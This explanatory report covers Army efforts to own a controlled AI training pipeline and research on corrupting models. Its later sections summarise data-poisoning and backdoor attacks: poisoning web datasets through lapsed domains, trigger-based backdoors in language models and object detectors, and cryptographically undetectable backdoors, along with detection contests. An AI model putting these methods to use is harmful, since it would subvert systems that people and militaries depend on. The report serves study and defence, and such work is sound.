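# Government-Owned Training Environments for Military AI

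## What is a trusted, controlled development environment for military AI?

A controlled environment for military AI is a set of computers, data stores and tools, under a defence organisation's authority, for training, testing and retraining the models the organisation uses. A model is a program that has learned its behaviour from examples. A typical military model learns from many labelled pictures of vehicles to pick out vehicles in drone video. Armed forces usually buy such programs from companies. A buyer who receives only the finished product has little way of knowing what went into it or whether someone hostile helped make it, so some defence officials think the work should be done in an environment they own.

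The US Army stated this idea most plainly in Project Linchpin. Bharat Patel, an engineer in the Army's intelligence and sensors office, started the project in July 2022, according to Army slides. It grew out of a gap in the programme for TITAN, a ground station that collects sensor data and passes it on for targeting. TITAN had a written requirement to use AI to lighten analysts' work, but its manager, Col. Chris Anderson, had no way to acquire any. Anderson recalled in Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI* that a few engineers on the staff proposed building an AI pipeline, and that the plan grew from serving one office to serving the whole Army.

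### The case for owning the pipeline

In *Pipeline as a Product*, Bono and Patel (2023) criticised contractors' tendency to deliver hardware, software and AI as a single stack. If every programme buys this way, the Army has to trust each contractor to apply the same strict security and has to send its training data to computers it does not control. They proposed separating the AI from the software around it and moving the training, testing and upkeep of models into one government-owned version of the pipeline that technology companies already use. Several programmes need to detect objects in imagery, for example, so one team could solve that problem for all of them.

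Much of this argument is about scarce engineers and duplicated spending. One passage lists specific attacks (poisoned data sets, camouflage, implanted trojans), to which the Army must respond by quickly delivering new or retrained models during operations. Bono and Patel were also describing their own programme before it had awarded its first contracts, so they could report only what they intended to do. Separating the parts also has a drawback. Andrew Reddie, who founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, told European Security and Defence in 2025 that a modular design does not necessarily deal with failures that arise when the modules are combined.

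Young Bang, then a senior Army acquisition official, made the security argument more directly in April 2024. Defense One's *The Army is trying to identify all the obstacles to adopting AI* quotes Bang as saying that dealing with poisoned data sets, adversarial attacks and trojans is "easier to do if you have developed it in a controlled, trusted environment" that the Department of Defense or the Army owns. Bang had just conceded that companies are better than the Army at developing and training models, and that the Army would rather leave that work to them because "they do that extremely well".

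According to Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs*, Bang expected the Army to take the best algorithms from companies, check them, and give them some additional training on military data that companies may never see. But he used the word "easier" about a model *developed* inside the controlled environment, and under his plan many models would first be developed outside it. The Army would control the final training of those models and have a safe place to inspect them, but their earlier training would have happened on someone else's computers, with someone else's data.

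Bang did not point to an incident either. In DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin* (2024), Bang raised the question of whether the team had found such attacks in Linchpin, but said only that they are known to be "out there in the environment or the enterprise". Jennifer Swanson, the Army official in charge of data and software, went further, telling Breaking Defense that any commercial language model learning from the internet "is poisoned today". That is true in the loose sense that the internet contains plenty of false and manipulated text, but it is not evidence that anyone has planted a working attack in a particular model. The Army's case in 2024 had a respectable basis in reasoning about who has access to what, but it did not rest on a record of attacks stopped.

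### From drone footage to a working model

The training pipeline runs from collecting and labelling data through training, testing and deployment to monitoring and retraining. *Project Linchpin*, a 2024 briefing by Patel and Anderson, describes the Army's version stage by stage. Suppose the Army wants a model that finds vehicles in drone video and identifies their type.

The environment first needs footage, stored where only authorised people can reach it. Ideally, each clip comes with its provenance, a checkable record of where it came from and who has changed it. The footage also has to match the place where the drone will fly. Patel told reporters that nobody should expect a model made for Europe to work unaltered in the Pacific, because "the trees are different, the biosphere is different". Suitable footage is hard to collect, even for an organisation that has drones in the air all day.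 Alan Shark of George Mason University told European Security and Defence that the Army's sensor data has historically been siloed, unlabelled or "dirty".

Next, people label the frames by drawing a box around each vehicle and recording what it is, such as a tank, lorry or school bus. The model will learn to reproduce these labels, so a careless or hostile labeller can teach it a mistake. Patel and Anderson therefore asked for "trusted labeling resources", along with automation and synthetic (artificially generated) data. Their joint work with the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had by then produced more than a million labels.

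In training, a computer runs frames through the model, compares each answer with the label, and adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, to bring the next answer a little closer to correct. The weights hold what the model has learned, and whoever has them can run, copy and alter the model. Developers usually start with a base model, already trained on general material, rather than with random weights. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller specialised set, here the Army's drone footage. Bang's "additional training" on military data fits this description.

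Testers then run the model on footage it has never seen and count its errors, both the vehicles it missed and those it reported where there were none. White House procurement guidance, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls for independent test data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles what the system will meet in use. Verification checks whether the model meets its specification, and validation checks whether it helps the soldier who uses it. Patel and Anderson also placed the search for trojans at this stage. Bono and Patel illustrate the stakes with a sensor that mistakes a school bus for a tank, or misses the tank.

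Deployment means sending the weights over cloud or tactical networks to the ground station or the drone, where a program called an inference engine runs them on live video. Because the model is separate from the rest of the software, the Army can swap it without replacing everything else, provided the network can carry the new version. Bradley Boyd of the Hoover Institution, who had no direct experience of Linchpin, told European Security and Defence that the military's links are not good enough to update forward-deployed models over the air, so those models will lag behind.

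Once the drone is flying, it sends its detections and new video back to the pipeline. Its accuracy drops when conditions in the field come to differ from the training data, for example when snow falls, the enemy repaints its lorries or a new type of vehicle appears. This loss of accuracy is called drift. Analysts correct the errors, and the corrections become new labels for retraining the model. This loop is one of the main attractions of owning the pipeline, but it also gives an enemy a way to influence the training data, since some of the returning video shows scenes the enemy could have arranged.

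### When the attacker acts

Poisoned data, trojans and adversarial attacks, which officials tend to list together, differ in when the attacker has to act. That timing determines how well a controlled environment can protect against each.

In data poisoning, an attacker puts false or manipulated examples in the training data before or during training so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In the drone case, someone with access to the labels might label a certain missile launcher as a farm vehicle so that the model learns to identify it as one.

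A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Many military sources call it a trojan. The attacker plants the behaviour by tampering with the code or the weights, or by poisoning the data, so backdoors and poisoning overlap. Later, the attacker activates the behaviour by showing the trigger in the field. Until then, the vehicle model may find vehicles normally and pass ordinary tests.

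An attacker using an adversarial input alters or stages the model's input after the model is finished, for instance by painting a pattern on a vehicle. This attacker does not need access to the Army's data, computers or staff.

Control over the data store and the training computers makes poisoning and planting a backdoor harder, at least for the part of training done there. It does not stop an enemy from painting a deceptive pattern on its own vehicle to fool the drone filming it, though a pipeline can help by testing for such tricks beforehand and retraining quickly afterwards. Bang's sentence is therefore strongest for the first two attacks and weaker for the third. The Army's planning soon became more detailed. By August 2024, Federal News Network reported, a draft "AI Layered Defense Framework" listed about 30 types of risk or attack and about 60 controls, with stricter controls for uses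 where the Army was less willing to accept risk.

### What there is to own

The term "government-owned" is imprecise because a defence organisation can own any of the following without the others: the data, the code, the computers, the model's weights, the staff's employment contracts, and the right to update the model.

The government should arguably put owning data ahead of acquiring algorithms, as officials on some of the more established federal programmes told GAO. Without its drone footage and labels, the Army could neither retrain the vehicle model nor test it independently. Rights to a model's output are separate and easy to overlook. The US disaster agency, FEMA, could not share the results of its damage-assessment model with state partners because it had not secured the necessary rights when it awarded the contract.

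The code includes the programs that clean the data, run the training and serve the finished model. GAO found that even Linchpin licensed some of its software, under its contracts for infrastructure and testing. Linchpin did not have all the computers it wanted either. Patel and Anderson planned a hybrid, partly cloud-based system, and their 2024 list of what they wanted from the department's AI office marks computing power and cloud storage as "Highly Desired!" The department has since requested $4.2 billion in its fiscal 2027 budget for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", a programme with no earlier funding, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. Linchpin's officials told GAO that government buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to support it for years.

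Holding a model is also different from owning it. For the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, the Army received proposals for AI targeting software at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Licence fees alone would have been more than $500 million a year across the fleet, and the Army turned the proposals down. A licence can also let an army run a model but forbid it to change anything, so the vendor keeps the right to update the model even if the weights are on an army server.

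Staff are perhaps the hardest of these for the Army to provide itself. Shark judged that the Army has too few people with the right skills and must rely heavily on contractors. The Army can formally own an environment while most of the people who handle the data and the weights work for someone else.

### Five ways to obtain a model

These kinds of ownership combine into five broad arrangements. Real contracts blur the edges, but the table gives the usual pattern.

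| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who controls the weights | Who can retrain the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting access to a vendor's model | The vendor's computers | The vendor | The vendor |
| A vendor's model hosted on a military network | Computers under military authority | The vendor, although a copy sits on the network | The vendor, or the military with the vendor's tools |
| Licensed weights | The military's computers | The military has a copy, on the licence's terms | The military, if the licence allows it |
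| An open-weight model fine-tuned in house | The military's computers | The military has its own copy; anyone can obtain the original | The military |
| A model built from scratch | The military's computers | The military | The military |

With rented access, the Army would send its drone footage to a company and get back a list of vehicles. Hosting the vendor's model on a military network improves secrecy by keeping the footage on that network, but it gives the Army no new information about how the company trained the model. If the Army licenses the weights, its engineers can examine the model and perhaps fine-tune it. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so the Army needs no permission to copy them, but an adversary can study the same base model. With both licensed and open weights, outsiders did the first and largest part of the training.

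Only a model built from scratch goes through all its training inside the controlled environment, and even then some of the data may come from elsewhere. Bang's claim is fully true of such a model, but his plan, in which industry supplies the algorithms and the Army does additional training, looks much more like using licensed or open weights. Sek Chai of Latent AI, a company that won a Linchpin prize, told European Security and Defence about a similar division of labour, in which most of the model is developed beforehand and secure infrastructure is used for the models and data that require clearances.

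Actual purchases tend to fall near the top of the table. Most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth across four federal agencies were for services. Officials on some of the most sophisticated programmes thought the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.

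### What became of Linchpin

Linchpin itself started on a smaller scale. DefenseScoop reported that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the software company Red Hat won Linchpin contracts in September 2023, worth a combined maximum of $2 million, for tools to vet AI. According to ExecutiveGov, small-business grants added nearly $10 million for five firms in fiscal 2024, and the Army expected awards worth $45 million by fiscal 2025.

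Officials often called Linchpin the Army's first AI "program of record", the Pentagon's term for an established acquisition programme with its own planned funding, but the label was premature. The project entered the planning phase of the department's software acquisition route on 1 November 2023, and *The Digital Ecosystem and Project Linchpin* (Patel, 2024), the announcement of a May 2024 webinar, still described it as a "pre-program activity". Patel had been open about this in April 2024, telling reporters that the team was doing "some basic model training" to work out its process and standards, and "not for performance or anything".

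In March 2024, the Army launched a 100-day plan to find the obstacles to adopting outside models, including poisoned data. During that period, it dropped its idea of requiring an AI bill of materials (a list of the data, software and models that went into a system) after companies objected. A 500-day plan followed in August, adding "Break AI", on how to test systems whose behaviour nobody can predict, and "Counter AI", on defending against an adversary's systems. At the time, officials expected Linchpin to have full funding in 2026.

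The Army changed course shortly before the 500 days were up. In October 2025 Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, the new head of the intelligence and sensors office, said that Linchpin was "going to probably get rebranded" as "AI and ML tools", but he did not see the Army "walking away from that capability". Minadeo (2025) reported in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* that the Army would fold it into Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, the network meant to replace the Army's separate command systems. By December Anderson had moved to the Army's command-and-control network office as project manager for data and AI. In *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), Joe Welch, the official overseeing NGC2, promised what is recognisably Linchpin's programme, with a pipeline for bringing in new models quickly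 and a way for soldiers to fine-tune them in the field.

GAO was still using the old name in April 2026. It listed Project Linchpin among the Army's AI acquisitions, in the present tense, and marked three other agencies' projects in the same list as retired. It is harder to tell how much of a working pipeline the project had become. Chai said in late 2025 that units across the Army were already adopting its approach, but Chai's company had an interest in its success. Boyd, who mentioned no such interest, called the project a good start but found the published material too general to show exactly what it was trying to do.

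NGC2 has moved quickly, and companies have a central role in it. In June 2026 the Army chose the defence firm Anduril to lead the network's common data layer, and DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) describes data, applications and AI models running through the company's Lattice software. A month later, the Army declared in *Army leaders* (2026) that the network was ready to scale across the force. The Army still controls which applications are allowed in. Welch told Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

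## How can a model be corrupted during training?

Training adjusts a model's weights until its answers match its examples, whether or not the examples are correct. Suppose every training picture of a tank with a yellow square on its side is labelled "lorry". The model will learn to treat the square as a sign of a lorry, and ordinary pictures of tanks will not correct the mistake, because none of them has a yellow square. An attacker who controls some of the material used in training can therefore corrupt a model without breaking into the computers that train it. That material can come from the public web, bought datasets, outside labellers, downloaded base models and fine-tuning data.

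### Public web data

Developers of large general models collect more text and pictures from the web than anyone could look through. To poison a model, an attacker has to get web content they control into a developer's collection. Many picture datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures afresh. When the owner of a web domain lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and decide what later visitors receive. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues priced the lapsed domains in ten datasets. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned pictures in that public dataset.

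They then replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained a model on that copy. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted. When they tried to get a chosen picture flagged as indecent, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. Each attack targeted one particular picture, which is a much smaller feat than making a model misread every tank of a certain type.

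Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random and designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers scored how much more unpredictable the model's text became when they added the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 points as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, with a rise of more than 200 points by the end of training.

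Those 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. They made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Their share of the smallest model's training data was 0.0035%, more than twenty times as high, but the attack worked about equally well on both models.

### Why a fixed number matters

If 250 poisoned documents are enough to corrupt a model of any size, adding clean data doesn't protect the model and only gives the attacker more text in which to hide the poison. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make models trained on more data harder to poison. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, and a model trained on ten times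 as much text would require 1.5 million. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models see more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but also need fewer examples to learn something, so the two effects offset each other.

The difference is easier to appreciate with an estimate of how hard it is to get a document into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at public comment sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's page. They found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of web pages. They then inserted test comments into saved copies of those pages and ran the copies through the tools developers use to extract and filter text. Extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages that held them passed the filters. Multiplying these figures gives an attacker about a 0.13%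 chance of success per page. At that rate, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which is feasible with automated commenting. Getting 155,000 documents in would take about 120 million pages.

It is less clear that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model something more harmful than gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* on agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on web text containing poison. They then trained each model further on clean data to turn it into an agent, and checked whether a trigger would make it issue a command that gives an attacker control of the user's machine.

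When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest model issued the command in 50.9% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, those rates were only 1.8% and 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

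However, 0.1% of that text was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 250, the attack failed in all five runs. The number of documents alone did not determine the outcome. With the rare-string trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents succeeded 20.8% of the time in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only 0.8% of the time in the 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on two and a half times as much text. These were single runs, so chance may account for some of the gap. Still, the results suggest that the figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour tested straight after the first stage of training, and that an attacker with a more useful aim may need far more.

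An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general also needs a large amount of corrupted data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on partly corrupted text with no trigger, and found that the models got worse as the corrupted share grew.

### Bought datasets and outside labellers

A model that finds vehicles in drone video depends less on the open web than a chatbot does, but its developers may still buy collections of pictures or pay another company to label their own. To corrupt a bought dataset, an attacker has to control part of the supplier's collection or the channel that delivers it. *Mirage* (2026) describes such an attack on models that detect objects in lidar (laser) scans. The attacker adds a limited number of scans that show an object with a special patch and leaves every label correct, so checking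 the labels would not reveal the attack. In the field, the model misidentifies an object carrying the patch as whatever the attacker chose.

An outside labeller could also poison the data more crudely, by labelling every missile launcher as a farm vehicle. This is probably the easiest kind of poisoning to catch. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning in military object detection, notes that thorough testing will expose a model that fails on a whole class of objects. However, the test works only if someone else labelled the test pictures, since a test set from the same labeller would contain the same false labels.

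A labeller who can also alter the pictures can tie the mistake to a trigger, and then ordinary tests do not reveal it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017), using a standard object detector and 8,612 pictures of American road signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker and labelled them as speed limits. They tried three stickers, and the resulting models classified between 90% and 94% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. On unmarked signs, the models' average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the added pictures. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

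In that scenario, the attacker was a company hired to do the training, so it could have changed anything. But it mainly used altered pictures and labels, which a data supplier or labelling firm could also provide. In *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Capt. Scott Pleasants, an Army Reserve officer, lists outside labelling services among the routes an attacker could use.

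Later results on object detectors are more mixed than the stop-sign result. According to *AutoDetect*, attacks on models that only name objects do not carry over directly to detectors, which must also find them. An attacker can try to make a detector misname an object or miss it altogether, and a military would have reason to fear both. *BadDet+* (2026) concludes that earlier attacks of both kinds had limited practical effect, partly because researchers had tested the trigger in only one position on the object, and presents a version that works more reliably under realistic conditions. *DETOUR* (2026) also reports a working backdoor in a detector that performs normally on clean images. The technique is improving, but a drone filming a moving vehicle from changing heights and angles is harder to attack than a camera in front of a stop sign.

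### Downloaded base models

An attacker corrupts a base model before the military obtains it, either by taking part in its original training or by replacing the file that people download. To test what happens when an unsuspecting user retrains such a model for a new task, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% scored by a model retrained from a clean base model. When the signs carried the old trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the model with the clean base.

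The backdoor survived retraining in a weaker form, causing more mistakes but no longer producing a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. The researchers then tried strengthening the backdoor before retraining, which lowered accuracy to 45.1% on marked signs but also to 68.3% on clean ones. The paper's headline 25% drop comes from this strengthened version.

These results matter for the Army's plan to take companies' models and train them further on military data. In experiments on language models, further training has removed backdoors only some of the time, so it still matters where the base model came from. In tests by Hu and colleagues, three rounds of clean training left the stronger backdoor almost unchanged. Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that further clean training gradually removed it. Graf and colleagues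 used poison that made models favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and a model roughly ten times larger kept less than 15%.

A military therefore cannot assume that its own fine-tuning will remove backdoors from a base model. It would have to test for them separately, which is difficult without knowing the trigger. A backdoor in a popular base model could also reach many users at once because, as Pleasants points out, every system built on the model would inherit it.

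### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is the part of training that a controlled environment is most likely to include. To corrupt it, an attacker has to get examples into a dataset much smaller than the one used for pretraining, perhaps through a contractor who writes or labels them. Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate such contractors, but add that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

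They also tested whether their finding about the fixed number of poisoned examples holds for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with poisoned examples that taught it to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

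Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite with a different kind of poison. Their examples gave a model a hidden fondness for a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, without mentioning it. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. One plausible explanation is that clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger and so do nothing to weaken the backdoor, whereas every clean example counteracts a general leaning.

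Whichever rule applies, small datasets favour the attacker in one way. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones make up 2.5%, a share an attacker could not reach on the open web. Small datasets also help the defender, because people can inspect 10,000 examples and find out who supplied each one.

### What the experiments leave open

Most of these researchers chose simple, easily scored target behaviours, such as gibberish, a change of language or a wrong road sign. Hu and colleagues used a dangerous command instead, but it was a fixed string that the model could memorise. They did not show that poison could plant behaviour that adapts to circumstances, such as an agent quietly adding a different flaw to each program it edits. A backdoor that subtly skews an intelligence summary would be more like this adaptive behaviour than like a fixed command.

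The models were also small. The largest one poisoned from scratch in these studies had 13 billion weights, and Hu and colleagues describe the leading models as orders of magnitude larger than their own. How size affects the risk is uncertain. In tests by Hu and colleagues, larger models were easier to corrupt, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect during fine-tuning. The two groups planted different behaviours and measured them differently, so neither result settles what would happen in a model hundreds of times bigger.

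The figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for a drone-video model either, because Souly and colleagues tested only language models. Gu and colleagues reported their poison as a share of the training data. In their simplest test, on handwritten digits, the attack still worked when altered pictures made up 10% of the data. An outsider would struggle to supply a tenth of an army's drone footage, though a labelling contractor might handle all of it.

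### Jennifer Swanson's two claims

At a conference in 2024, Swanson said that any commercial language model learning from the internet "is poisoned today". Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* reports that she also said of the Army, "I don't think our data is poisoned now".

The first claim is true only in a loose sense. If she meant that attackers have corrupted all these models, the evidence does not support her. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had used their lapsed-domain method on two large picture datasets. They found no attack, only a domain reseller showing advertisements. Their search covered only that method and those datasets, so it cannot rule out poisoning of commercial language models. Experiments since then make it credible that someone has poisoned one of those models, or will.

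Swanson called generative AI "fixable" and said the Army's main concern was the algorithms that will inform battlefield decisions. To fix generative AI, she proposed training a language model on verified military data inside a secure environment. That would work for fine-tuning, but training a model from scratch would be much harder because of the amount of data required. Even the 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' tests, which is small by current standards, needed 260 billion tokens. An army would therefore almost certainly start from a base model already trained on web data.

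Her second claim is plausible, because most outsiders cannot reach the Army's sensor data, but she was judging access and did not cite any inspection of the data. In 2024 the Army had good reason to think its data was clean, but no dependable way to check. At the same event she asked, "How do you know that your data has not been poisoned?" and said that about a hundred companies had been unable to tell the Army how to run a trusted pipeline. Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian of the Army Cyber Institute, which was helping Linchpin with security testing, said in AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities* that the ability to assess AI systems comprehensively for such attacks, and to train people to do it, did not yet exist at scale.

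### Has anyone poisoned a military model?

Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory, at least in a crude form. In 2016 Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because hostile users had led it to post offensive messages, a case that *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) treats as data poisoning. The users didn't need access to Microsoft's computers because Tay learned from its conversations with them. An enemy could similarly influence a model that learns from drone footage by staging scenes for the drone to record.

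*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, rates the maturity of each technique. It rates the poisoning of training data as "Realized" and the poisoning of a model itself, for instance by changing its weights, as "Demonstrated". Neither entry names a military victim.

None of the officials or researchers discussed so far has cited a deployed military model that an attacker poisoned. Pleasants, who argues that the danger is urgent, bases his account of poisoning on the *BadNets* research. The real incidents he cites are Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid, which targeted ordinary control software. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because an armed force that found a backdoor in one of its models would have good reason to keep it secret, and a model with a backdoor may appear to work normally until someone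 triggers it.

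## Can a buyer tell whether a finished model has been tampered with?

A military would have much less reason to own the training if it could buy the best model on the market and reliably check it for backdoors. Cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection, at least in some simple kinds of model. Engineers have built scanners that find most of the backdoors in their tests, but those backdoors were much cruder than the ones in the proofs.

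### The proof that a trainer can hide a backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank inspects the model it receives and can easily measure its accuracy on past applications that the company has never seen. But the company has kept a secret backdoor key, which lets it get whichever decision it wants on any application by altering a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

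A contractor that trained the Army's vehicle detector might similarly work out a slight change to a picture that makes the model classify a tank as a lorry. To use that change against a drone, an enemy would also have to reproduce it physically, for instance with paint, and the proof does not cover that step.

Suppose an inspector receives a model without knowing whether the company trained it honestly or added a backdoor. The backdoor is called "undetectable" if no inspector with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the difference noticeably better than by guessing. The proof has two versions, which differ in how much the inspector may see.

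The weaker version covers any model that sorts inputs into classes, but it assumes the inspector can only feed the model inputs and read its answers. The company adds a check for digital signatures to the model. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can verify it with a public key. The altered model treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, and the model answers as the original would. When the signature is valid, the model gives the company's chosen answer. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an assumption behind nearly all cryptography. An inspector who can read the weights might still notice the signature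 check, because the company has done nothing to disguise it.

The stronger version defeats even an inspector who has the weights, the network's design and the training data. It covers two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer between input and output. One of them computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $x$ is the input, written as a list of numbers. The training program picks $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and then learns the weights $w_i$ from the data. The company runs exactly this program on exactly the data the bank specified, and cheats only when it draws the random numbers. It arranges them so that adding the secret key to $x$ shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. That turns each cosine into roughly its negative, so the sum changes sign and the decision flips.

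Without the key, the rigged numbers look random. An inspector who could tell them from untampered ones could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), whose difficulty cryptographers rely on to protect data against quantum computers. For the other type of neural network, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a small group of fully connected points hidden in a large random graph, a problem called planted clique. The backdoor has a practical weakness, because anyone who obtains both an original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

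The stronger proof does not cover the vehicle detectors and language models that a military would buy, because these have many layers and training usually adjusts their initially random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether its backdoors would survive further training, although they show that the signature check usually does. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody can build a practical test that clears every model from every vendor. But the theorem does not show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a modern vehicle detector.

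### Why a data poisoner has less power

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether an attacker who can only poison the data could use the same kind of secrecy. This attacker chooses a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers and labels the training examples accordingly. The attack succeeds only if the model learns the rule from those examples. But a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot choose a rule that the model can learn and this defender cannot.

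Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights confirmed this. The attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstruction rose together when the secret rule depended on a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when Kaneko based the rule on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which a new buyer normally lacks. It also does not cover attackers who use a secret to design the training inputs, rather than only changing the labels. Even so, it helps explain what a military gains by running the training itself. An outsider who slips false labels into a dataset plants a rule that others could in principle learn. A dishonest trainer can also rig the random numbers or edit the weights, and the proofs that backdoors can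 be undetectable depend on that extra access.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing your hands without first looking for germs.

The method grew out of an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers to 15% of sums, and nobody knows which ones. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, adds it to 20, subtracts it from 30, and has the program compute 27 + 23. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 gains nothing, because the user almost never gives the program that sum.

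The same approach provably works if the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. The buyer doesn't need to have the weights or trust the vendor. However, nobody has found a simple formula that links a picture's pixels to the presence of a tank, so the method can't yet clean a vehicle detector. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

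### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began testing model inspection in 2020. Its TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models because buyers often cannot see how a vendor trained them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests in which evaluators, chiefly at the US standards institute NIST, trained sets of models with and without backdoors. The evaluators gave competing teams some of these models for practice and ran the teams' detectors on the rest, which they kept on their own servers. In some later rounds, teams received only one clean model and one tampered model for practice.

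The teams settled on two main methods. In weight analysis, a scanner looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This is fast and works best on small models, when the inspector has similar models for comparison. In trigger inversion, a scanner searches for a pattern that changes the model's answers as a trigger would. This was arguably the more successful method, but it takes far more computing. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours to check one object-detection model by trigger inversion, while the contest allowed ten minutes. One team cut this to a few minutes by focusing on the most suspicious pairs of objects and the most promising parts of each picture.

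The evaluators scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best trigger-inversion results were between 0.86 and 0.93 on models that classify pictures. On object-detection models, the type closest to a drone's vehicle finder, the best results were 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds. In a round on language models, two teams scored 1.00. On models that classify network traffic, the reported result was only 0.71.

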